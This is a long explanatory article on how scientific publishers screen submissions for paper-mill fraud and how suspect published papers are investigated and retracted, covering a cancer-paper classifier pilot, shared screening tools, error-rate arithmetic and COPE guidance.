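An editor can reject a fake manuscript with one letter, but retracting a published paper usually takes an investigation, correspondence with the authors and a public notice. Peer review offers limited protection, because reviewers typically assume that the research is real and don't look for fraud, according to GIJN's *Telltale Data Signs of Bogus Scientific Papers and Fraudulent Academic Research*. Many publishers therefore run software on manuscripts as they arrive and ask staff to examine any that raise concerns. Three journals have added the cancer classifier to these checks.

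### The pilot at three journals

The three journals belong to one major publisher, which Scancar and colleagues do not name. The journals run the classifier on cancer-related manuscripts inside their online submission systems. If it flags a manuscript, people do a second round of checks, using other tools as well. The journals never reject a manuscript because of the flag alone, only after "serious integrity findings". They don't tell authors about a flag, since a paper mill could use that information to change its templates.

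Neither the publisher's name nor any results were public by 5 December 2026. Results may never appear, because Scancar and colleagues say that the pilot involved no data collection. This is a missed opportunity, because staff at the three journals have to investigate flagged manuscripts anyway and can ask authors for original images and laboratory records. Counting how many flagged manuscripts had serious problems would have provided the first evidence of how often the flags are right in ordinary use.

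Barnett told QUT that the team had "essentially built a scientific spam filter". Like an email spam filter, the classifier sorts text by its wording and doesn't check whether the contents are true. But email filters improve because users correct them when they hide genuine messages. The classifier would need similar corrections from editors, and journals would have to keep a record of its mistakes.

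Nobody has published a test of the classifier on submitted manuscripts. The team trained and tested it on published abstracts, which reviewers and copy editors had often improved. Submitted manuscripts may contain clumsier English, and it is unclear how this would affect their scores.

### Following a manuscript through the checks

Suppose a team at a provincial hospital submits a paper reporting that a microRNA speeds the growth of gastric cancer cells. The journal's software first compares the text with published papers and highlights matching passages. Some overlap is normal because laboratories describe the same procedures in similar words, so editors look at how much text matches any single source as well as at the total. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) gives 5% as a typical warning threshold for one source.

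A mill can avoid this check by paraphrasing, so the software also looks for tortured phrases. Springer Nature's page *Research Integrity* describes checks for "non-standard phrases", irrelevant references, and references to retracted papers. An honest author can easily cite a retracted paper without knowing it, but a long list of irrelevant references is harder to explain.

The next step is to check the images. One publisher uses a commercial program called Imagetwin, according to *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), a report commissioned by the industry's trade association, the International Association of Scientific, Technical and Medical Publishers (STM). Such software looks for pictures that appear twice in a manuscript or match pictures published elsewhere.

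Reagents and cell lines deserve particular attention in cancer research. If the hospital team used a cell line called BGC-823, an editor could find it on a list of misidentified lines. Scancar and colleagues note that this line appears almost exclusively in papers from Chinese institutions. Even if the team used it in good faith, the experiment would be unreliable. Software like Labbé and Byrne's could check the nucleotide sequences. But reagents are not among the checks in STM's most detailed example of a publisher's screening system, or among the six in Wiley's paper-mill service. Cancer journals would do well to add reagent checks, since authors can verify the results themselves.

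The journal also needs to know whether the authors exist and did the work. More than 7,000 journals now collect ORCID identifiers, according to STM, and some publishers ask for institutional email addresses or links to institutional profiles. An identifier helps distinguish researchers with the same name, but a doctor who buys a place on a paper also has a valid one, while an honest doctor may prefer a private email address. Identity checks are therefore better at exposing invented authors and reviewers than at exposing people who buy authorship.

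Screening at submission can't catch problems that arise later, such as an author buying a place on the paper after acceptance. One publisher in STM's report screens manuscripts on arrival, after revision, and again before acceptance. In the last round, publishers can check what changed during revision and whether the peer reviews had any substance. If the gastric cancer paper has gained three authors and ten references since its first version, someone can ask why.

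### Simultaneous submission and the STM Integrity Hub

A paper mill can save time by sending one manuscript to several journals at once and taking the first acceptance. Editors can't freely share confidential manuscripts to compare them. In October 2023, STM (2023) announced a pilot of a system to find duplicate submissions across publishers while keeping the manuscripts confidential. Participating publishers included Taylor & Francis, IOP Publishing and the engineering society IEEE.

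By May 2024, 12 publishers were using it to screen 35,000 manuscripts a month and finding that 1% were duplicates, according to *A community-driven boost for research integrity*, an article on Elsevier's website. That is about 350 a month. A duplicate is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't show that a mill wrote the paper, because an impatient but honest author might also break the rule against simultaneous submission.

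The duplicate check is part of the STM Integrity Hub, a shared platform that STM launched in 2022. A publisher can connect its editorial system to the Hub, run a manuscript through several tools and decide for itself what to do with the results. Elsevier and Springer Nature have each given the Hub detection software that they developed. STM (2025) reported in September that more than 35 publishers had integrated the Hub into their editorial workflow, and that it offered 15 independent tools and connected to seven editorial systems. Publishers were screening 125,000 papers a month through it and intercepting about 1,000 for suspected paper-mill activity. Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* gave the same figures in January 2026, though by then the Hub had 49 member organisations.

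One thousand out of 125,000 is 0.8%, a surprisingly low share. Even if only 2% of the manuscripts came from paper mills, that would be 2,500 a month, and the Hub would be intercepting at most 40% of them. But STM does not explain what it counts as an interception. The figure may cover only manuscripts that staff rejected after an investigation, and publishers may stop others with their own software.

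The Hub also covers only part of the literature. Publishers use it to screen about 125,000 manuscripts a month, or 1.5 million a year, while 5.7 million articles, reviews and conference papers were published worldwide in 2024. The number submitted must be larger still, since journals reject many manuscripts. Publishers outside STM can join if they sign a legal agreement and pay fees based on how many submissions they receive, as STM's *Integrity Hub* explains. Those fees should make the Hub affordable for small publishers, but publishers that don't want to screen their submissions can still stay out.

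United2Act, the coalition against paper mills, began in 2023 with support from STM and COPE, the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow. When STM reported on it in January 2026, it had 58 signatory organisations, including publishers, institutions and technology companies. It doesn't screen manuscripts. Its first five working groups dealt with education, corrections to published papers, research on mills, how to establish trust in authors, and dialogue between the groups affected. A second phase, which began in September 2025 and is planned to last two years, covers education, the responsibilities of each group, and outreach to funders. This work may eventually reduce demand for bought papers, but the Hub is more useful to an editor who has a suspicious manuscript now.

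### The tools that publishers use and sell

Wiley began testing its Papermill Detection service in March 2024, with help from Sage and IEEE, according to NISO's *Wiley Announces Pilot of AI-powered Papermill Detection Service* (2024). The Society for Scholarly Publishing says the service compares a manuscript with known mill papers, looks for tortured phrases, and checks for unusual publishing patterns among the authors. It also tries to verify their identities, detect AI-generated text, and judge whether the paper suits the journal. The last check may help identify mill papers because a mill that submits in bulk may not care much about a journal's subject.

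The Publication Plan's *The paper mill problem* (2024) reports that the service flagged 10% to 13% of manuscripts in the test run. Wiley later put the share at up to one in seven, according to GIJN. This is more than ten times the share intercepted through the Hub, but Wiley was counting flagged manuscripts, some of which will have turned out to be genuine.

Clear Skies, founded by Adam Day, a critic of the classifier, sells a tool called the Papermill Alarm. According to Chemistry World, the tool uses network analysis, a method borrowed from bank fraud detection, to combine the results of separate checks into one score. For example, an author's unusual email address may mean little unless the manuscript also shares a reference list with three suspect manuscripts. Other systems show a separate traffic light for each check, which takes longer to read than a single score but shows an editor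 what to investigate.

Frontiers' own software, AIRA, runs more than 40 checks on each manuscript. Frontiers has also connected AIRA to Clear Skies' services, including the Papermill Alarm, according to Research Information's *Frontiers broadens AI‑driven integrity checks with dual integration*. On its *Research Integrity* page, Frontiers says that it has a 69-person integrity team and rejects around 32% of manuscripts before peer review. That figure includes rejections for quality as well as integrity, so it is not an estimate of how many manuscripts are fake.

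The most useful published results come from *PLOS One*, a large journal that covers all sciences. In *Sustainable Approaches to Upholding High Integrity Standards*, Hoch and Chenette studied what they call "megacases", integrity problems that affect many papers at once. The journal found two in 2021, involving 214 articles, and 25 in 2024, involving 4,310. Over the same period, the share of submissions it rejected without review rose from 13% (5,188 of 40,548) to 27% (16,160 of 59,425). In 2024, it rejected more than 3,000 submissions linked to megacases, about 5% of the total it received.

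Hoch and Chenette, who both work for PLOS, measure success by dividing the number of suspect submissions by the number of suspect papers already published. This ratio rose thirteenfold, from 0.70 in 2022 to 9.09 in 2024, mostly because suspect submissions rose roughly tenfold, from about 370 to 3,900. Affected publications fell only from 530 to 427. Screening probably helped, since the journal would otherwise have published more of the suspect submissions. But the ratio can also rise because mills send more manuscripts, and it leaves out any fakes that nobody has noticed.

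| Where | Share of manuscripts | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| STM Integrity Hub, 2025 | 0.8% | Intercepted for suspected paper-mill activity |
| *PLOS One*, 2024 | over 5% | Rejected with concerns linked to a megacase |
| Wiley, 2024 test run | 10–13% | Flagged as possible paper-mill work |
| *PLOS One*, 2024 | 27% | Rejected without review for any reason |
| Frontiers, current figure | around 32% | Rejected before review for any reason |

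The figures in the table can't be used to rank the publishers or their tools, because each figure counts something different. To compare the tools, publishers would have to run them on the same manuscripts and report how many alerts staff later confirmed.

### What happens with 1,000 manuscripts

A 2022 report by COPE and STM covered 53,000 manuscripts submitted to six publishers and found that 2% to 46% of submissions were suspect, depending on the journal. The table below shows how the cancer classifier would sort 1,000 manuscripts if 2%, 10% or 46% of them came from paper mills. Based on its error rates in the internal test, it would flag 86.6% of the mill manuscripts and 4.4% of the genuine ones.

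| Share from mills | Mill manuscripts flagged | Genuine manuscripts flagged | Mill manuscripts missed | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17 | 43 | 3 | 29% |
| 10% | 87 | 39 | 13 | 69% |
| 46% | 398 | 24 | 62 | 94% |

(With the specificity rounded to 96%, there would be 36 false alarms at 10% instead of 39.)

At the journal with few mill manuscripts, most flags are false. If each flag takes two hours to check, staff would spend 120 hours checking 60 flags to catch 17 mill manuscripts, or about seven hours per manuscript caught. If 10% of manuscripts came from mills, staff would spend about 250 hours, more than six working weeks for one person, but only about three hours per mill manuscript caught. At 46%, the total would be about 840 hours. Screening software can't solve a problem that large, and the publisher should also look into why mills target the journal.

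False alarms could be much more common at a journal that mostly receives routine laboratory papers from China. If the classifier flagged 12% of genuine manuscripts, the rough estimate above for Taiwanese and Chinese controls, a 10% mill share would produce 108 false alarms and 87 true ones. With the external test's error rate, there would be only eight false alarms. A journal can't plan its staffing sensibly with a range that wide, which is another reason to regret that the pilot collected no data.

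Adding tools can help or hurt, depending on how editors combine them. Suppose a second check catches 60% of mill manuscripts and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones, and its errors are independent of the classifier's. If staff investigate only manuscripts that both tools flag, the 39 false alarms expected when 10% of submissions come from mills fall to two, but the journal misses 48 mill manuscripts instead of 13. If staff investigate anything that any tool flags, false alarms increase. With 15 independent tools that each wrongly flag 2% of genuine manuscripts, 26% of genuine manuscripts would be flagged at least once.

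STM says more work is needed on false positives, because too many of them create "unsustainable workloads". Some large publishers now have integrity teams of more than 100 people, but many small ones have no dedicated team. An overworked editor at a small journal may start to ignore the alerts or, worse, reject every flagged manuscript to save time.

### What a false alarm costs an honest author

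If the three pilot journals follow their rules, an honest author whose manuscript is flagged loses only time. The staff check the images and data, find nothing wrong and send the paper to reviewers. But a delay of even a few weeks can matter to a doctoral student who needs a publication to graduate.

The rule against rejecting a manuscript on the flag alone is hard to enforce. Journals turn down many honest manuscripts for being unoriginal or of little interest, and an editor who has seen a flag may read the manuscript less charitably. The author would then receive an ordinary rejection letter and not know that the classifier had played a part. To guard against this, the publisher could hide the flag from the editor who judges the science and show it only to the integrity staff. It could also check whether flagged manuscripts that its staff had cleared were rejected more often than similar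 unflagged ones.

Chinese authors already have experience with a related kind of software, which estimates whether AI wrote a text. *论文AI检测亟待划定边界* (何, 2026), an article in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that in a recent press test, three leading services each gave a paper written entirely by a person a score above 25%. One detector had earlier given a probability of more than 60% that AI wrote "Moonlight over the Lotus Pond", a classic essay by Zhu Ziqing, who died in 1948.

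More than 100 Chinese universities use such scores when they review theses, usually with a limit of 30% to 40%, and some journals use them to decide which manuscripts to consider. Authors who wrote the paper themselves but exceed the limit can do little except rewrite it until it is barely recognisable or pay a service to lower its score.

These tools do a different job from the cancer classifier, so their error rates can't be used to judge its accuracy. But experience with them shows the risk when institutions use a probability as a pass mark. The pilot avoids this by leaving the decision to people, though authors still have no recourse.

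A journal could be more open without helping paper mills much. It could ask everyone who submits a laboratory paper for original images and proof of where the cell lines came from, and examine the flagged manuscripts most closely. Honest authors would have a chance to provide evidence, and mills couldn't tell from the request whether a manuscript had been flagged.

### Rejected manuscripts can go elsewhere

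A mill can submit a rejected manuscript to another journal. Bodo Stern, a former editor of *Cell*, told the reporters whose article GIJN republished that there are more than 50,000 journals and that bad papers eventually get published. If five journals each used a different check that caught 87% of mill manuscripts, and their errors were independent, a manuscript sent to each in turn would have about a 50% chance of passing at least one check. It would then still have to pass peer review.

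Screening may therefore push mill papers toward journals that do less of it. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) provides some signs of this by comparing submissions in the first quarter of 2026 with those in 2025. Submissions rose 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter, and 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. The article adds that the difference proves nothing on its own. Very small numbers also vary a lot by chance, so a journal that happened to have a poor year in 2025 would probably grow in 2026 even without mills.

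Publishers' main reply is to share the checks more widely. If all journals used the same classifier, an unchanged abstract would receive the same score everywhere, and a mill would gain nothing by resubmitting it elsewhere. But an honest author whose abstract was wrongly flagged would also face suspicion at one journal after another, without knowing why. Shared screening therefore makes it more important to record when staff have cleared a manuscript, so the next journal can see the result of the investigation as well as the flag.

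Even partial screening has some value. Each rejection delays the mill, and a mill that settles for an obscure journal earns less because customers pay more for places in prestigious ones. An obscure journal also exposes the paper to fewer readers who might rely on it.

### New templates and generative AI

Scancar and colleagues expect mills to adapt as detection threatens their income. They propose retraining the classifier on newly confirmed mill papers, but a paper can serve as an example only after a mill sells it, a journal publishes it, someone becomes suspicious, and the journal retracts it. The mill may have abandoned the template by then. Journals could shorten this delay by training on manuscripts they stopped at submission, but only those with independent evidence against them, such as copied images. Otherwise the classifier would be trained on its own unconfirmed predictions.

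Generative AI makes it easy to reword a template for every customer. Maupin and colleagues, who include Barnett, tested this with papers based on NHANES, the US health survey. They first found 411 papers that covered only 156 different analyses between them, including six papers in one year on how the same measure of diet and lifestyle relates to chronic kidney disease. They then gave language models some of these papers and asked for three new manuscripts with wording as different as possible. The manuscripts had total similarity scores of 26%, 19% and 14% in a leading plagiarism detector, and no single source reached the usual 5% warning level.

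This is strong evidence that plagiarism software can't stop reworded papers, although three manuscripts are too few to show how often rewording works. It doesn't show that the cancer classifier would fail too, because the classifier relies on patterns typical of mill papers rather than copied passages. A language model might leave those patterns in place or replace them with its own. Nobody has published a test of this, but the team could easily run one by having a model reword the 239 mill papers that the classifier caught in the internal test.

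Checks that don't depend on wording should last longer. A language model can reword a sentence about a misidentified cell line, but the cell line is still misidentified. Rewording also doesn't correct a wrong nucleotide sequence or hide that a group of manuscripts came from one computer. Image checks are less reliable, since AI can now generate new images instead of copying old ones. Yuan Junpeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told 何 that peer review basically fails against AI-made references, data and figures. This gives journals good reason to ask for original data files, which are harder to fake convincingly than a single picture.

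### When the editor is part of the problem

A corrupt editor can ignore the software's warnings. Undisclosed ties between editors and authors also seem to be common. Retraction Watch's *Thousands of research studies violate journal policies on collaborations between editors and authors* (October 2026) reported on a tool that searches for past collaborations between editors and authors. The tool found more than 10,000 papers at two publishers that broke the journals' own rules. Most of these cases may have nothing to do with mills, since researchers in a small field often know one another. But they show that journals fail to enforce a fairly simple rule, even when the evidence is in public records.

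The best response is to have someone other than the editor review the alarms. At Frontiers, integrity staff finish their checks before the handling editor sees a manuscript. Some publishers also check the peer reviews after an editor decides to accept a paper but before the authors are told. At *PLOS One*, 26 of the 50 megacases involved concerns about peer review, so a publisher that screened only manuscripts would miss much of the evidence. A central team can also compare editors. If one editor accepts 80% of flagged manuscripts and colleagues on the same journal accept 20%, the team should look at that editor's decisions.

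This works less well at a small publisher where the editor and the owner are the same person, and it doesn't help if the company itself wants the publication fees. In those cases, universities, indexes and readers have to apply pressure from outside.

### Refusing papers based on public datasets

Some journals take a blunter approach to formulaic papers based on open health data, refusing a whole type of study unless it meets extra conditions. The formulaic papers report associations such as one between vitamin D and depression in men over 65, an example from Institut Pasteur's *Les éditeurs sévissent face aux réutilisations inappropriées de bases de données publiques* (2025).

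*Expert Opinion on Drug Safety*, a Taylor & Francis journal, has the strictest rule. It covers studies that search FAERS, a US database of suspected drug side effects, for drugs with unusually many reports of a particular side effect. The journal published 174 of these studies in 2024, nearly 60% of its output that year. In late July 2025, it stopped considering them unless its editors had invited them, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025). The journal had already been rejecting more than 80% of submissions and could not keep up even with extra staff.

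Frontiers takes a milder approach. Since May 2025, it has required all health-dataset studies to confirm their findings with independent data. *Frontiers in Pharmacology* rejected 739 FAERS submissions after July 2024 and published nine after updating its guidelines in 2025. The counts cover different periods, so they don't give an exact acceptance rate, but clearly few papers are accepted.

PLOS also tightened its standards, though accounts of the change differ. DocCheck's *Demokratisierung der Wissenschaft oder Beibehaltung exzellenter Standards* says that editors automatically reject papers based on public datasets unless the authors have done further work to show the results are robust. PLOS describes the policy in milder terms, as common standards for the research question and the age of the dataset, along with a reporting checklist. The *Journal of Global Health* also uses a long checklist.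 According to NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*, Rumi Chunara, a researcher at the university who sometimes uses public data, considers the new policies reasonable and says such checklists take a lot of time but improve the work.

Authors can read these rules, which is an important advantage over the classifier. A team planning a FAERS study knows before it starts what a journal will require, and nobody has to accuse it of anything. The rules don't depend on style, so rewording a paper won't get around them. They also suit papers that are useless but not fraudulent. Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist in Grenoble who studies the FAERS papers, told Retraction Watch that it is very difficult to retract them for fraud "because there is no fraud". A journal that can't easily retract such a paper later has more reason to be strict at submission.

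But Khouri himself gives an example of useful research that a ban could block. An analysis of side-effect reports suggested that pioglitazone, a diabetes drug, might raise the risk of bladder cancer. Later studies supported this, and regulators changed the drug's label. Liu Wei of Zhengzhou University, whom the article named as an author of several FAERS papers, commented that journals should review such studies more strictly instead of refusing them. Another commenter replied that there are far too many papers for competent reviewers to sort through. Both have a point. The Frontiers rule is a reasonable compromise because it gives a serious team a way to prove its case, though it favours researchers who have access to a second dataset.

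*More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) suggests practical steps to help journals and reviewers recognise formulaic submissions. Journals should check whether any rule they adopt works. When one publisher in STM's report introduced a policy on what it called "fast-turn science", it tracked whether submissions changed, whether the papers improved, and whether rejection letters made the new requirements clear to authors.

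Cancer journals could adopt the requirement for extra evidence without refusing any subject. For every study of one gene in one cell line, they could require the full reagent sequences, the uncropped images and a recent test confirming the cells' identity. A paper mill could fake these too, but having to do so for each customer would raise its costs. Honest laboratories would also face more work and expense, which would be hardest on those with little money, so publishers that charge large fees could reasonably pay for some of the tests.

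## How is a suspect published paper investigated?

An editor who retracts a published paper has to state the grounds publicly. Under COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), retraction is for papers with content or data so flawed that readers can't rely on the findings. The classifier scores only the wording of a paper's title and abstract. That score isn't grounds for retraction, because the wording doesn't show whether the experiment was actually done.

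By the estimates above, retracting every flagged paper would remove between 21,000 and 108,000 genuine ones. A flag is a good reason to investigate a paper, but editors must base any retraction on what they then find.

COPE's guidance on investigating suspect papers is influential but not legally binding. COPE's executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, said in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026) that the organization "is not a regulator". In July 2026, COPE introduced a new Code of Conduct with mandatory standards for its members, and it is revising how it handles complaints about members.

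### From a concern to a decision

An investigation usually starts with a specific concern. In 2018 the *American Journal of Cancer Research* published a paper on SNHG1, a little-known molecule. Frank Cackowski, an oncologist in Detroit, read that it might interact with chemical reactions he was studying as a target for prostate cancer drugs. He and his colleague Steven Zielske ran experiments and found no link. Zielske also noticed that two of the paper's graphs, supposedly of different cell lines, were identical. GIJN reports that he posted his doubts on PubPeer in 2020 and wrote to the editor, and that the journal retracted the paper for falsified materials or data.

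Zielske had pointed out identical graphs that the editor could check. If he had written only that the abstract resembled other abstracts, the editor would have had to find the graphs without help.

The editor first assesses whether the concern is credible. For suspected paper mills, COPE's *Systematic manipulation of the publication process* (2021) sets out separate actions for low, medium and high confidence. A flag alone would probably count as low confidence. A flagged paper that also names a misidentified cell line and shares an image with another group's paper would rank much higher.

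If the concern holds up, the editor writes to the authors and asks for evidence that could settle it, such as uncropped images or raw measurements. The flagged papers go back to 1999, and honest authors may have lost the files for the older ones, so missing files are weak evidence of fraud. In Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, Kristin Inman of the American Physiological Society lists data that are no longer available among COPE's grounds for an expression of concern, not for a retraction.

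When an editor has credible grounds to suspect misconduct, COPE advises telling the authors' institution as early as possible. The editor judges whether the paper is reliable and leaves the question of blame to the institution. An editor who is confident that a paper is unreliable should retract it without waiting for the institution to finish.

While an investigation is under way, the journal can warn readers by publishing an expression of concern. COPE issued guidance on these notices alongside its new retraction guidelines in September 2025. It recommends publishing one if a credible concern will take several months to resolve, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. Elsevier had already put such notices on 60 papers in its journal *Chemosphere*, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher slaps 60 papers in chemistry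 journal with expressions of concern* (2024). In one notice, the journal cited unusual changes to the authorship and possible undisclosed conflicts of interest, and said that the editors were contacting the authors.

A flag together with one independent problem, such as a wrong nucleotide sequence that affects the main result, would be a much better basis for such a notice than a flag alone. Putting a notice on every flagged paper would warn readers quickly, but COPE reserves these notices for substantial and credible concerns, and tens of thousands of honest authors would have no specific charge to answer.

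The editor then corrects the paper, retracts it or leaves it alone. Corrections are for small errors that don't affect the conclusions and aren't connected with misconduct. To retract a paper, the editor needs either clear evidence of a problem, such as unreliable or fabricated findings, or serious concerns about who is accountable for the research. The 2025 guidelines name paper mills as an example of fraud. If the editor can't resolve the concern, the expression of concern can stay on the paper permanently.

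### Judging papers as a batch

This procedure suits a single paper better than the output of a mill. Participants at a COPE (2020) forum noted that the signs of a mill are easier to detect across many papers, which may share a layout, an experimental approach or similar figures. *Addressing concerns about systematic manipulation of the publication process* (COPE, 2023) therefore gives editors separate advice for batches, which are sets of papers whose common features suggest that they came from the same mill. Editors apply one standard to the whole batch and can decide on all the papers at the same time.

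COPE advises editors to request data only if the response could change their decision. Raw data would not help much, for instance, if somebody invented the peer reviewers. Editors also often can't tell genuine files from fabricated ones without the institution's help, and checking the files for hundreds of papers takes a lot of staff time.

Editors also have to judge the authors' explanations together. Suppose 12 groups at 12 hospitals have published papers with the same unusual figure layout, and each says it copied the layout from a colleague. One such reply would be believable, but 12 in almost the same words, sent on the same afternoon, would strengthen the case against all the groups. COPE therefore suggests comparing the text, timing and origin of replies.

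Editors don't need direct proof that a paper mill wrote the papers. COPE says that patterns in the content, authorship or peer review are often enough to destroy an editor's trust. Editors then choose between retraction and a milder notice according to how much trust they have lost.

Papers in a batch resemble one another, and COPE lists similar language among the features that may link them. The flagged papers arguably qualify on that basis, but the classifier was trained on 2,202 retracted papers of varied origin, and its score doesn't show which flagged papers belong together. Before treating its 39,753 flagged papers as batches, Elsevier would have to sort them into groups that share a template, images or reviewers. It has the full texts and could do much of this with software.

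Two recent batches of retractions by Sage show what evidence has been enough to retract a paper. Sage retracted 43 papers from a computing journal in July 2026 because they showed signs of third-party involvement and attempts to manipulate peer review, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* (2026). In August it retracted 34 from another journal for reasons that included tortured phrases, suspect peer review and manipulated citations. Wording therefore counts as evidence, but Sage did not rely on it alone, and a reader can see a tortured phrase on the page.

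Journals have also announced mass retractions because papers resembled others by different authors, according to editorials described by Candal-Pedreira and colleagues. Unlike a classifier score, such a resemblance can be checked by comparing the papers side by side.

COPE accepts that a batch may include papers by authors who had nothing to do with the fraud. Since 2025 it has recommended offering these authors a fresh review before the retraction notices appear. This would be essential for any batch identified through the flags. The possibility of honest papers in a batch also matters for the classifier, because some of the retracted papers it was trained on may have been honest work from a corrupted batch.

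The wording of retraction notices makes retracted papers from paper mills hard to count. In 2023, COPE advised against using the term "paper mill" in notices, because it may not make the problem clear, and against including details that could help mills evade checks. Some publishers write "third party editing service" instead. The "paper mill" tag in the Retraction Watch Database therefore probably misses some retracted mill papers.

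### What made the Hindawi retractions possible

Wiley's retractions from its Hindawi journals are the main precedent for acting on thousands of suspect papers at once. Scancar and colleagues count nearly 11,000 retractions and 19 closed journals over two years, while GIJN puts the retractions at more than 11,300.

Many of the suspect papers were in special issues, which are collections of papers on one theme managed by a guest editor. COPE warns that special issues are particularly vulnerable to manipulation. They also make an investigation easier, because a guest editor who accepted one fake paper probably handled others in the same issue. Wiley owned all the journals, so its staff could search their submission and review records for the same people and habits. It could also apply one standard to every journal and afford to close 19 titles, whereas a publisher that depends on one or two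 journals could not afford to close them.

The flagged cancer papers have only one thing in common, which is that the classifier flagged them. The cancer collection covers 11,632 journals, so each journal has an average of about 22 flagged papers over 26 years, or less than one a year. Publishers' archives may hold evidence like Wiley's for some of these papers, but the classifier used none of it. As of 5 December 2026, no publisher was publicly known to be looking for such evidence except BMC, which is reviewing the citation findings.

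The six publishers with the highest shares of flagged papers, about 34,000 in total, are the closest parallel to Hindawi. One of their journals, *European Review for Medical and Pharmacological Sciences*, accounted for 166 of the 1,182 paper-mill retractions that Candal-Pedreira and colleagues found up to June 2022, so its publisher knew about the problem long before the classifier flagged 2,834 of its cancer papers. If those papers share reviewers or handling editors, a batch investigation could work much as it did at Hindawi.

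Far fewer cancer papers have been retracted than flagged. In June 2025 the Retraction Watch Database held 2,270 retracted paper-mill papers from the cancer collection, equal to about 0.9% of the number flagged. Even if 108,000 flags are wrong, the remaining 153,000 are 67 times the number of those retractions. Wiley retracted about 5,500 Hindawi papers a year. At that pace, retracting 153,000 papers would take 28 years, though several publishers could work at the same time.

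### How long investigations take

Candal-Pedreira and colleagues found that retracted paper-mill papers had been in print for a median of almost two years. Journals with higher impact factors tended to retract sooner. Retractions in general typically take about 2.4 years, according to *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026), based on the Retraction Watch Database.

These figures are measured from publication rather than from the first complaint, because journals don't usually disclose when they learned of a problem. They also exclude papers that were never retracted, which can make a journal look much more diligent than it is. If a journal retracts three of 100 fake papers after two years and ignores the other 97, its median time to retraction is two years. This example is realistic, since 97% of the 712 faulty genetics papers that Byrne and colleagues identified remained uncorrected.

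Reporting papers in bulk doesn't necessarily speed up investigations. Fabian Wittmers, a postdoctoral researcher at Oregon State University, began sending batches of suspect papers to a biology journal in April 2025. The journal has retracted 12 of the 352 he has reported, according to Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues*. Only one of the 12 was among the more than 100 papers the journal retracted for manipulated peer review.

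Publishers can be slow to investigate even after a finding of misconduct. Elsevier said in August 2026 that it would "soon" investigate two papers co-authored by the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini. Two critics had formally asked for the papers to be retracted more than a year earlier, and two institutions had found him guilty of misconduct in related work nearly a decade before (Retraction Watch's *Elsevier to ‘soon investigate’ two Macchiarini papers* (2026)).

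COPE tells editors to publish a retraction as soon as they are confident that a paper is seriously flawed, but sets no deadline. Its chair, Nancy Chescheir, said that cases vary too widely to set one. Andrew Grey, an integrity investigator at the University of Auckland, called the advice on timing too vague and said that a notice should appear within a few weeks of the decision. He has a good point, because publishing a notice after a decision is mostly a clerical task, even though the length of an investigation may be unpredictable.

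A committee of the US National Academies proposed benchmarks in November 2026. The National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* says editors would assess a concern within four weeks. By 12 weeks they would have published a final or interim notice, or be deciding what to do, and by 25 weeks they would have resolved most cases. It also says the committee wants journals to disclose when they learned of a problem, which would let outsiders measure the delays.

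The committee designed these benchmarks mainly for concerns about individual papers and allowed more time for complex cases. To investigate its 40,293 flagged papers in 25 weeks, Springer Nature would have to complete about 1,600 a week, more papers than it retracted in all of 2025. It could still assess a random sample in that time.

The committee also goes beyond COPE's guidance in wanting journals to look for errors themselves instead of waiting for complaints, for example by auditing a whole journal or monitoring sites where readers post concerns.

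### What institutions and the Chinese authorities do

A university or hospital can find out things that an editor can't by inspecting laboratory notebooks, asking who bought the cell lines, and interviewing the authors separately about who did the experiments. But it has a motive to find nothing, since a scandal would damage its reputation. The National Academies committee therefore wants editors and institutions to work independently but share what they learn.

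Most of the flagged papers come from Chinese institutions, which account for 177,907 flags. Many of these institutions are probably hospitals. Candal-Pedreira and colleagues found that, of retracted mill papers, 97% came from authors in China and 77% had a first author based at a hospital. A busy provincial hospital may have nobody with the time or training to examine a western blot. Large universities have more staff, but also more cases. Jilin University had 484 papers retracted in ten years and Shanghai Jiao Tong University 306, according to Pesquisa FAPESP.

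After the mass retractions at Hindawi, China's Ministry of Education ordered universities to list all their papers retracted in the previous three years, as *Nature* reported in February 2024. The universities also had to explain each retraction and investigate any misconduct. In October 2026, Retraction Watch linked to news that China was intensifying its crackdown on misconduct.

An audit of this kind begins with retractions, so it misses suspect papers that journals haven't retracted. If the editor waits for the university to investigate and the university waits for a retraction, neither will act. COPE's rule that editors needn't wait for institutions is a sensible way to prevent this. As of 5 December 2026, no Chinese university or ministry was known to have opened an inquiry because the classifier had flagged a paper.

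The link between retraction and punishment also makes retraction riskier for honest authors. Bishop, who served on the National Academies committee, said that authors should not associate retraction with the stigma of misconduct. That will be hard to achieve where universities respond to a retraction by looking for someone to blame. Authors there have good reason to fight a retraction, even for an honest mistake, and editors have more reason to insist on evidence beyond a flag.

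### Are editors or publishers answerable?

The 2026 retractions at *Science of the Total Environment*, an Elsevier journal, have made this dispute public. The journal is not a cancer journal, and the classifier was not involved in the case.

Clarivate removed the journal from its Web of Science index on 18 November 2025 over concerns about article quality. Elsevier's first investigation had led to dozens of retractions for fraudulent peer review. A spokesperson then told the newspaper *El País* that the company was investigating conflicts of interest more broadly (quoted in For Better Science's *Schneider Shorts*, 2025). Retraction Watch reported that by late September 2026 the journal had retracted 165 papers that year, most of them in August. Most of the notices cited suspicious changes in authorship or editors' conflicts of interest. Associate editors had handled at least 50 of the papers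 despite having collaborated with the authors.

*Who is to blame for a journal's recent glut of retractions?* (Ross, 2026) asks whether editors who handle hundreds of papers a year can keep track of such things, or whether publishers need better systems. The answer depends on the problem. An editor who handles 200 papers a year, each with six authors, sees 1,200 names and could easily miss one added during revision. Software can compare the author lists in seconds, so the publisher is mainly to blame if nobody notices. But editors can recognise their own co-authors without software, so they are responsible for taking on those papers, although the publisher is also responsible for not checking.

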